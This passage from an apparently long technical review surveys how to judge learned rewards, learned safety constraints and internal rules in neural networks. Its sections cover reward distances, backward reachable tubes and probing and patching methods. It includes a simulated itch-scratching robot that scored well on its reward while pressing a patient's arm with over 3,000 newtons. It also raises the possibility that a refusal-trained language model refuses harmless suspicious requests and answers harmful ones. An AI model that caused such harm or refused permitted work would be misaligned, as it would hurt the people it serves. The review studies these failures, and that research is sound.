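Policies trained with the tuned rewards learned faster on all four tasks and often reached a higher true reward. This doesn't show that the smaller distance caused the improvement, because tuning also made the rewards smoother and therefore easier to optimize. The researchers had first trained the models on the true rewards, so that the models could partly solve the tasks, and then removed access to those rewards during tuning. The result may not apply to a model whose reward is wrong in a more basic way, and Koussios and colleagues found that tuning couldn't fix such models.

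*RoboReward* (2026), a robotics study, used a simpler measure and also found a link. It reports a strong positive correlation between how accurately a reward model scores robot behavior and how well policies trained with that model perform. Reward models that scored partial progress were more useful for training than those that only judged success.

### Why the results differ

The October study compared rewards that were already fairly good. On the robot-arm tasks, most methods produced rewards about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Existing methods also had little room to improve on many of these tasks. The distance separated sensible rewards from random ones, as it had separated usable from useless rewards in the 2020 maze experiment, but it couldn't rank the sensible ones.

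Narrow coverage may be part of the reason. The October study used transitions only from competent policies, which rarely drop an object or miss a target. Policies in training often do both, and a good reward helps them recover. The comparison therefore left out many of the states in which the rewards most affected learning. Koussios and colleagues used a mixture of random and trained behavior for three of their tasks and random cube positions for the fourth. This could explain some of the difference between the studies' results, although the tasks and types of reward also differed.

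A task can also have several good rewards. The reference reward for the robot-arm tasks adds up points for reaching, grasping and placing an object, while the benchmark score counts only successes. A reward that weights these steps differently could produce just as many successes and still have a positive EPIC distance from the reference.

Performance depends on how easy a reward is to optimize as well as on what it rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) separates the two, aiming for rewards that match the intended task rather than ones that are good for training. It judges a learned reward by whether it ranks recorded runs in the same order as the true reward. When a distance is used to measure this kind of match, a weak correlation with performance is less of a problem, as long as nobody takes a small distance as proof that training will succeed.

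The reference may not be the best reward either. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a racing agent trained on a reward written by a language model outperformed GT Sophy, the established agent whose reward served as the reference, so moving closer to GT Sophy's reward wouldn't necessarily have been an improvement.

The more serious possibility for safety is that the reference reward itself permits harm. The October study trained a simulated robot to scratch a patient's itch, a task outside its EPIC comparison. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A learned reward at distance 0 from that reference could have had the same fault.

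## Learned constraints that forbid the wrong set of states

An evaluator can draw a constraint's forbidden region on a map and compare it with the obstacle the designer had in mind, so a constraint seems easier to judge by content than a reward function. *Inverse constraint learning*, which infers a constraint from safe demonstrations, tends to recover a region larger than the obstacle. The robot that gave the demonstrations behaves the same way with either region, so the difference may appear only when another robot uses the learned constraint.

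### A game between a policy and a constraint

Safe demonstrations are informative because of the rewards the expert passed up. If a shortcut would have earned more than the expert's route, something must have ruled it out. The expert had no reason to take a shortcut that would have earned less, so its absence from the demonstrations is no evidence of danger.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treated this inference as a game between a policy and a constraint, with rounds like those in the earlier grid example. Once the policy has collected as much reward as the current constraint allows, the constraint changes so as to penalize it as heavily as possible compared with the expert:

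ĉ = arg max over c of (1/K) Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

K is the number of tasks, πₖ is the learner's policy for task k, πₖᴱ is the expert's, and J(π, c) is the total cost policy π incurs under constraint c. The full version also averages over the learner's policies from earlier rounds. In practice, the constraint is a classifier trained to distinguish the states the learner visited from those the expert visited.

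A constraint that forbids everything off the expert's route would also do well in this game, but it would be useless for any other task. Kim and colleagues therefore use several tasks that share a constraint. A kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each task takes the expert through different states, and the constraint has to allow all of them.

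### Failure set and backward reachable tube

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Qadri, Swamy and colleagues asked which set of states this game recovers. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* also contains every state from which the system can no longer avoid the harm. A car 5 meters from a tree at highway speed hasn't hit anything, but it is already in the tube. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also distinguishes satisfying a constraint now from being safe.

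A state is safe if some way of controlling the system from there keeps it out of the failure set forever, despite any disturbance, such as wind. The tube consists of all the other states. It depends on how the system moves, so better brakes shrink the tube and ice enlarges it, while the failure set stays the same.

Engineers who know the failure set and the dynamics can compute the tube with *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. This method models the system as a game in which the controller steers away from failure and the disturbance pushes toward it. For each starting state, it computes the smallest margin from failure that the system reaches when both act optimally. The tube is the set of starting states for which this margin is negative.

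### Why inference recovers the tube

Suppose one expert maximizes reward while staying out of the failure set, and another maximizes the same reward while staying out of the tube. Qadri and colleagues proved that the two have the same optimal policies, because both restrictions permit the same policies. A policy that enters the tube will eventually fail, so a policy that avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so avoiding the tube means avoiding the failure set too.

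No amount of safe demonstration data can then show which set the expert had in mind. The same argument applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies inside the tube, so all these constraints produce the same behavior for this robot.

That result leaves a tie, and a second theorem shows that exact inference settles on the tube. The learner starts with no constraint and acts partly at random, because of entropy regularization, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert also acts partly at random, but never enters the tube. The best classifier gives each state the score

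ĉ(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. Everywhere else both frequencies are positive and the score is finite. After one round, the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube. The classifier can't separate states where a crash has happened from those where it is merely inevitable, because the expert visits neither.

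The theorem assumes a perfect solver, a constraint that can be any function of the state, and an expert random enough to visit every safe state. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition is hard to guarantee. With many tasks, the demonstrations only have to cover the safe states collectively. The algorithm also forbids any safe states they miss, so in practice the learned set is roughly the tube plus those missed states.

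The proof also assumes that failure is certain from inside the tube, although the tube is defined using the worst possible disturbance. In ordinary wind, an expert might pass safely through a state from which only a perfectly timed gust would cause a crash. The result applies most clearly when there are no disturbances or the expert guards against the worst ones.

### The car experiment

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. The car had to reach a goal without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. They trained expert policies that were given the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They did this for an agile car and a less agile one, then ran five rounds of the game on each set of demonstrations. They separately computed each car's true tube on a grid of 8 million cells.

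Both cars move forward at 0.6 by default. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5, while both limits are 0.7 for the less agile car. Disturbances can push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, faster than any disturbance can push it forward. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so it needs much more room.

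The less agile car had the larger tube, and in both cases the learned region looked similar to the computed tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the mismatches to parts of the state space that the demonstrations barely covered. They also plot accuracy, precision and recall averaged over three runs, but according to the caption these compare the learned set with the true failure set, so the maps are clearer evidence that the learned set was the tube.

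The agile car's tube was hardly larger than the obstacle, which may explain why researchers hadn't noticed the difference between the two. Many experiments in this field use robots that can stop or turn almost instantly. For such a robot, a crash becomes inevitable only at the last moment, so the tube and the failure set nearly coincide, and a learned constraint seems to match the obstacle.

### A braking example

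Two cars approach a wall at 10 meters per second, and the intended rule is that they must not hit it. One brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared and needs 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 meters to stop. The other brakes at 5 and needs 10 meters. Demonstrations by the first car would never show it within 20 meters of the wall at this speed, so a constraint learned from them forbids being that close. A constraint learned from the second car forbids being within 10 meters at the same speed.

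Each constraint works as well as the intended rule for the car that gave the demonstrations. If the cars exchange constraints, the result also depends on how each car uses the constraint it receives. A car that uses it as a *state check* brakes only once its current state is forbidden, while a car that *plans ahead* chooses its actions so that it never reaches a forbidden state.

| Constraint | Car | Use | Starts braking | Result |
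|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from weak brakes | Strong brakes | Either | 20 m away | Safe, but twice as early as necessary |
| Learned from strong brakes | Weak brakes | State check | 10 m away | Hits the wall at about 7 m/s |
| Learned from strong brakes | Weak brakes | Planning ahead | 20 m away | Stops at the wall |
| Intended rule | Either | State check | On contact | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |
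| Intended rule | Either | Planning ahead | At its own stopping distance | Stops at the wall |

In the second row, braking over the last 10 meters reduces the car's speed squared only from 100 to 100 − 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50. In the third row, planning prevents the crash because the car calculates that if it starts braking less than 20 meters from the wall, it will end up too close for its remaining speed.

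An overly cautious constraint can also make a task impossible. If the car with strong brakes starts 15 meters from the wall at 10 meters per second, it can stop easily, but the borrowed constraint forbids its starting state.

Qadri and colleagues analyze transfer for a learner that plans ahead. They agree that a constraint from a clumsy robot makes an agile one too cautious, and that a constraint from a perfectly agile robot does no harm to a clumsy one. They also expect a constraint from a moderately agile robot to make a clumsier one too cautious, but the third row suggests otherwise. A robot that can avoid failure can stay outside its own tube. If that tube contains the more agile robot's tube, the borrowed constraint rules out nothing the clumsier robot could safely have done.

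### Moving constraints between robots and tasks

Liu and colleagues say that constraints learned from data can generalize across environments. But Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call transfer to new environments largely unexplored, since most studies apply a constraint in the same environment where it was learned.

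A simpler option is to skip the constraint and learn a reward that includes the expert's caution. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proved that for some tasks, every reward inferred this way has an optimal policy that is unsafe. For example, a safety limit let the earlier expert take one action only 75% of the time. Without the limit or regularization, a reward can make that mixture optimal only if both actions are equally good, so taking the limited action every time, which breaks the limit, is also optimal.

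Yue and colleagues studied a related shortcut, which adds a learned correction to a known reward. They found that it needs only (1 − γ)² times as many samples as learning a constraint, or a hundredth as many when γ is 0.9. But a change in the reward or the dynamics can cancel the correction. A penalty of 5 may keep a delivery robot out of a playground when cutting through saves 4, but won't when a new job makes cutting through worth 10. A separate constraint doesn't have this problem, and Yue and colleagues proved that it preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share.

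Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a learned constraint would transfer to other robots. They started with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for moving away from its starting point. Ant walks backward more easily than forward, so they forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start and inferred this constraint from an expert's runs. Their method includes a term that discourages forbidding more than the data require. They then applied the learned constraint to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple Point robot with a different task, moving in a circle.

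With this method's constraint, both new robots did as well as experts. A rival method based on imitation learning had matched it on the original Ant, but the rival's constraint failed on both new robots. Robots trained with it committed no violations but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint. This suggests that the rival's constraint forbade far too much, which the original robot's behavior had not shown.

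Ant and Point have little in common except position, so Anwar and colleagues relearned the constraint from Ant's coordinates alone for the test on Point. This probably helped, because a constraint that depends only on position can't include a stopping distance that grows with speed. Qadri and colleagues likewise suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics.

A learned constraint can also include part of the expert's task. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) infer one overall reward from the demonstrations and split it in two. They look for the task reward that explains as much of the expert's behavior as possible, using features a person chose as relevant to the task, and treat the remainder as the constraint.

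Jang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the robot succeeded with objects it hadn't seen in up to 89.1% of trials, a rate up to 72% higher than that of the next best method, from Anwar and colleagues. In this and two other simulated tasks, the new method had the lowest violation rate of the six compared. In a separate test that checked the content of the constraints directly, the new method's constraint had almost no correlation with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with it.

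### Recovering the obstacle itself

The tube depends on both the obstacle and the robot's dynamics, so another approach is to account for the dynamics separately. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied robots with a *safety filter*, which changes a planned action only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. An observer who sees both the planned and the filtered action can infer the obstacle's direction from the change. The size of the step then gives the distance.

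For a circular obstacle of radius r, the filter uses the margin h = d² − r², where d is the distance to the center, and limits how much of the margin the robot can lose in one step. Suppose r is 1 meter and the robot may lose at most half the margin. A robot heading straight for an obstacle whose center is 3 meters away has a margin of 8, so in one step it can get no closer than √5 meters and moves only about 0.76 meters. Someone who knows the filter's rule, the radius and the length of this step can find the original distance by solving a quadratic equation, which Nguyen and colleagues proved has exactly one positive solution. The method recovers the obstacle's actual position, but it requires the dynamics, the form of the filter and the action the robot would otherwise have taken. Human demonstrations seldom include that action.

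*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs less information. It trains a model of the dynamics on safe demonstrations and uses the model to simulate small changes to the expert's actions. A changed run must have broken the constraint if its reward, plus the most it could still safely earn afterwards, is higher than the expert's. A run that ends in a state with no safe continuation doesn't count as better. In theory, this separates actual failures from states where failure is inevitable but hasn't happened yet. The practical version separates them less clearly, because it estimates future reward from the expert's data and raises the average penalty over the whole run, including the approach to the obstacle.

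Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four mazes. They measured overlap, which is the area shared by the learned and true unsafe regions divided by the area that either one covers. Overlap averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method, which also had access to possibly unsafe data. The share of time steps with a violation fell in every maze, from 17.4% to 4.2% in one and from 14.0% to 8.0% in another.

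This is good evidence of a more accurate map, but the overlap test can't show whether the method learned the obstacle or the tube. The test compared the regions at zero speed, where the tube is no larger than the obstacle because a robot at rest can stay where it is.

Qadri and colleagues suggest a third approach, which they leave for future work. It would collect demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two braking cars, this would leave the 10-meter constraint, and cars with better brakes would bring it closer to the wall. The result can be no tighter than the constraint from the most agile robot. Combining constraints would also remove most gaps in coverage, since different robots are likely to miss different safe states. But if even one learned constraint misses part of the obstacle,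 the combined constraint permits that part.

### Constraints as readable formulas

Most of these constraints are neural networks that score one state at a time, so they can't express a rule that depends on what happened earlier, such as waiting until a light turns green. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) instead learns formulas in *temporal logic*, a notation for conditions on sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It uses the same game, but a genetic algorithm proposes the constraints by combining and mutating formulas. The algorithm favors short formulas that every demonstration satisfies and the learner's earlier runs violate.

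An evaluator can compare such a formula with the intended rule line by line. In one navigation task, the robot must always stay more than 0.2 from red regions, and more than 0.25 from blue ones until it comes within 0.08 of a green one. The learned formula has nearly the same numbers (0.205, 0.267 and 0.081), but it puts the condition about red inside the "until". If the robot starts at a green region, the formula is satisfied immediately and red regions are no longer off limits. A careful reader could find this case without running the robot, even though a few ordinary tests could easily miss it.

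Cho and colleagues also measured how often runs that satisfied a learned formula broke the intended rule. The rate was 1.3% for this formula and 18.5% for one about visiting three colors in order. It was 0% for a task in which a roller wipes a surface and 11.2% for one in which a gripper slides a peg into a shallow hole.

The researchers then trained new policies under the learned constraints in unfamiliar environments. For the peg task, the training holes were tilted by at most 10 degrees and the new ones by 45 or 90. The new policies broke the intended rule in 63.3% of runs. The other methods had violation rates above 85.9% across the tasks, except for one that did better on the wiping task but often got stuck at the start.

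The difference between 11.2% and 63.3% suggests that much of the trouble with the peg came from training the policy, since the training method allows some violations in exchange for reward. The measure also counts a run as failed after a single bad moment, and the violations were small on average. Judging the formula by the 63.3% alone would therefore underrate it. A physical robot arm trained with the learned constraint inserted pegs into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees while keeping stable contact.

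### When the tube is the right answer

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, consider it an advantage to recover the tube. The states outside it form the largest set in which the system can remain safe forever, and a safety filter needs that set. In the braking example, each car's own learned constraint worked as a state check, whereas the intended rule was useless for that purpose.

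Yang and Sibai use the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a *control barrier function* on the labels. This function is positive in safe states, and some available action can always keep it from falling below zero. A filter then picks the allowed action closest to what the robot's ordinary controller wanted. They compared this method with the same training on correct labels:

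| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, correct labels | Success, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding a circle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked nearly as well as correct labels for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of the quadrotor's drop came from a shortcut that speeds up training. Without the shortcut, its collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with correct labels. Two earlier methods that also learn barrier functions from demonstrations had collision rates of 65.7% and 75% on this task.

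In the first task, the learned constraint also forbade open areas far from the obstacle, because the demonstrations had stayed near it. Yang and Sibai expect this excess caution wherever data are sparse. The developer also has to tune the score above which a state counts as unsafe, and the results depended heavily on that choice.

Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward function. A value function gives the return a system can expect from each state. The tube makes it easier to find a safe policy for the robot that gave the demonstrations, because it rules out states from which failure is unavoidable. The failure set is easier to reuse on a different robot, but someone then has to work out the new tube.

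To compare content, the evaluator therefore has to decide which set the constraint should match. If a company plans to use the constraint on several vehicles, the obstacle is the better reference, and the 20-meter constraint is wrong. If the constraint is a filter for one car with weak brakes, that car's tube is the right reference, and a constraint that matched the wall exactly would let the car crash.

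## Probes and causal tests of the rule inside a network

A safety rule trained into a language model can't be plotted like a learned constraint, so judging it by content means looking for it in the network's internal activity. Researchers may find that they can *read* a property from that activity, such as whether a request is harmful, that the network *uses* this information to produce its output, or that what they read *predicts* the network's behavior on new kinds of input. Experiments have shown that these findings can occur separately, although evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

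### Reading a property

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To train a *probe*, a researcher runs the model on labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records a hidden state h for each. The researcher then fits a simple classifier to these states, without changing the model's weights, and measures its accuracy on new examples. The probe is usually linear, which means it computes a weighted sum w · h + b as its score and predicts "harmful" if the score is above zero. The weights w define a *direction* in the space of hidden states, and a state further along this direction gets a higher score.

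High accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. Hidden states keep much of the information in the text, so a flexible classifier with enough data can learn almost any labeling from them. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same probes to predict those tags. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorizing which word has which tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

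| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe did nearly as well on meaningless tags. Considering selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network encodes something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

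*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had questioned the underlying assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. Its own prompting-based probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

A control task also can't show which of several correlated properties a probe detects. If the harmful requests in the training data are mostly curt commands and the harmless ones are mostly polite questions, a highly selective probe may be detecting tone rather than harmfulness.

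In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule they had chosen themselves. Their agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, which never send a shape to the same bucket. Its only feedback is whether each move was accepted. The trained agent typically tries one rule and switches to the other after a rejection. The researchers examined its hidden states with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few features. One feature was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. That fits an agent trying out one of the two rules.

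Tan and colleagues treat how the agent behaves and what it represents as separate questions. They answer the second only by inspecting its internal features, without altering any to see whether the agent's moves changed. They also trained the autoencoder partly to reproduce the agent's action scores, which made features that match actions more likely to appear.

### Testing whether the network uses it

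To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to intervene. A common method is to *ablate* the probe's direction, which means removing it from the hidden state while the network runs:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers often take a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

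*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that neither conclusion follows, because the ablation doesn't remove the property. Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but the network still stores y, and a new probe can read it from the second copy. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second.

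Jiang found this in small networks trained on tasks such as *parity*, where the network tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After ablation, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original. Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. On parity and a second task, removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the networks hardly used the information. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

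The layer where a probe works best may also differ from the layer where ablating the probe's direction does the most damage. In a 12-layer pretrained model tuned to count bracket depth, the probe did best at the last layer, but ablation did the most damage four layers earlier. Jiang's stricter test covers only information that a linear probe can find, so a property could remain in the network in a more complicated form.

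A direction can also affect the output without being specific to the rule. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models and found a direction for favorable or unfavorable stance. Adding it changed moral judgments in every model but also changed evaluations unrelated to morality. An evaluator who tested only moral examples might have mistaken it for a moral rule.

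For this reason, an intervention needs a comparison, such as the effect of ablating random directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports near-perfect probes for several moral categories, each trained on only 32 pairs of examples. Ablating a category's direction mainly disturbed text about that category. The paper describes this causal evidence as preliminary because it didn't include a comparison with random directions.

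### When a part seems to do more than the whole

Another kind of intervention, *activation patching*, copies activity from one run into another. Suppose a model answers a harmless request and refuses a harmful one. A researcher runs it on the harmless request, replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from the harmful run, and measures how far the output moves toward refusal. To find which part of the state matters, *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a direction and copies only the component along it. Researchers have generally taken a larger effect as stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept.

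The learned part often has a larger effect than the whole state, which is puzzling because the whole contains the part. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved when this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let w measure how strongly the output responds to each entry of the state. To a first approximation, which is accurate for small changes, copying the whole state moves the output by w · Δ. Copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 moves it by

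(w · d)(d · Δ).

If a researcher divides the state into perpendicular directions, the directions' effects add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others move the output the opposite way. The proof checker Lean verified all the first-order results.

The problem appears even in a state with two entries. Suppose the first entry records harmfulness, and the harmful and harmless requests differ only in that entry, so Δ = (1, 0). If the output responds equally to both entries, w = (1, 1), and copying either the whole state or the first entry alone has an effect of 1. But copying along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the state by about (0.85, 0.35), for an effect of 1.21. The effect exceeds 1 because this also changes the second entry, which is identical in the two runs.

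Suppose instead that the output responds only to the second entry, so w = (0, 1). The model ignores harmfulness, and copying the whole state has no effect. Copying only the part along the halfway direction changes the state by (0.5, 0.5) and the output by 0.5. A researcher who looked only at this last number would wrongly conclude that the model acts on harmfulness. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a real model with a similar geometry, in which a probe could detect a question's moral framing although the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

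Training for a large effect favors these directions. For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that one direction can have is

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|),

which exceeds w · Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models on 90 tasks. At the last hidden state before the output, DAS with its usual training objective typically had between 1.6 and 3 times the effect of the whole state, depending on the model. They then started from the same initial directions but trained them to match the effect of switching the entire input, which at this point equals the effect of the whole state. The result was typically within 3% of that target, so most of the excess had come from the objective.

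Deeper inside six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state, alone or together with another part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of the DAS effects at these 4,300 locations were small.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state beside every learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, a researcher should attribute the excess to the method. If the whole state has no effect at a location, a learned effect there should not count as evidence that the network uses that location. The comparison needs no training, but it checks only the size of the effect, so a direction that passes may still not be the one that carries the concept.

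### Predicting the rule from training data

Safety evaluators mostly want to know what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether internal activity on familiar inputs could tell them. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data:

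- *Counting*: a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- *Nesting*: a string is valid if the counts are equal and no closing bracket comes before the opening bracket it needs.

Half of the training strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `(()`. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of these kinds. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like `)(`, which satisfy the counting rule because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but violate the nesting rule because the brackets are in an impossible order.

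Of the 270 networks, 66 followed the counting rule on every test string and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Another 18 used an unintended shortcut, calling a string valid if it began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would have failed on many training strings, so these networks must have relied on something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

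Depth strongly influenced which rule a network learned. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned nesting, while two-layer networks leaned toward it and three-layer networks varied widely. Some of the variation came from chance, since changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could change the rule. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical because the networks' outputs form clusters. But by their own counts, roughly 130 of the 180 deeper networks followed nesting on between 10% and 90% of the test strings, so there may be no clear answer to which of the two rules such a network has.

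To predict the split, Li and colleagues looked at *attention heads*, which pass information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and takes more information from those with larger weights. The researchers recorded these weights at the end of each string, where the network gives its answer. They called a token a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. A network needs information about violations to check nesting, but not to count brackets. A head counted as *hierarchical* if its weights separated violations from other tokens in at least 80% of the training-type strings that contained both.

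Among the deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed nesting on most of the new strings. However, 32% of the networks that followed nesting had no hierarchical head, so the test missed them.

Part of this success comes from the training settings. Li and colleagues tested predictors on held-out networks and measured how often each one ranked a nesting network above another network, where guessing gives 0.5. A predictor based on the presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, while one based only on the number of layers and other settings scored 0.95. But when the held-out networks had settings that the predictors had never seen, the settings-based predictor fell to 0.54 and the head-based one fell only to 0.73. Looking inside the network was most useful when the predictor had no data from similar networks.

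### Predictive patterns that work against the rule

The obvious explanation is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, which erases any pattern. The result depended on the type of head:

- *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to violations. Networks with these heads followed nesting less after the ablation.
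- *Sign-matching* heads attend to violations only if the string's last token is one, and otherwise to the other tokens. Networks with these heads followed nesting *more* after the ablation.

Both types of head were about equally good signs that a network followed the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads worked against that rule. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

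This reversal appeared when they classified heads by their behavior on the new strings. When they used behavior on training-type strings instead, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-type strings consistently favored violations on the new ones, so the description of a head's role didn't carry over reliably.

The effects of ablation on familiar strings didn't predict its effects on new ones well either. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed behavior on new strings substantially. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. An evaluator who ablates a component during ordinary operation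 and sees no change therefore has little reason to call it irrelevant to safety.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. Heads that attended to the main auxiliary again predicted which rule a model would follow on new sentences. In this experiment, though, erasing their patterns changed the results by less than a percentage point.

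Li and colleagues conclude that prediction is worthwhile even without a causal explanation. They compare it to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. In terms of Marr's levels, they want to know the function and the algorithm, and they treat the heads as clues to both. But they could establish the correlation only because they had hundreds of similar networks and knew in advance which two rules to look for, advantages that a developer with one large model doesn't have.

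Causal information can still improve predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model would answer unfamiliar questions correctly. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The researchers first located the internal variables that the model used to answer ordinary questions correctly. For each new question, they copied the values of those variables into runs on questions the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the output changed to match. If it did, the model was probably still using the method that worked on ordinary questions. Across five tasks with unfamiliar inputs, this improved a standard measure of prediction by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods.

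These results are compatible because Huang and colleagues try to predict whether one model will apply a known mechanism to a given input, while Li and colleagues try to predict which rule a network has learned. Huang and colleagues located their variables with DAS, which may have inflated the effect sizes they found. Success on new inputs is a separate test that inflated effects alone would be unlikely to pass.

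### Harmfulness and refusal

Refusals by language models raise the same question as the bracket strings. A model trained to turn down harmful requests may have learned to avoid causing harm, or to refuse requests that resemble those it was trained to refuse. Both rules produce the same refusals on ordinary tests. On unfamiliar requests, the second rule would lead the model to refuse harmless requests that look suspicious and answer harmful ones that don't.

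Earlier researchers had found a *refusal direction*, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its hidden states. Many took it to represent harmfulness as well. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the two are distinct. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. At each point, they grouped harmful requests that the model refused into one cluster and harmless requests that it accepted into another. They then checked where the model's mistakes fell relative to these clusters.

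| Request | Nearest cluster at the end of the request | Nearest cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

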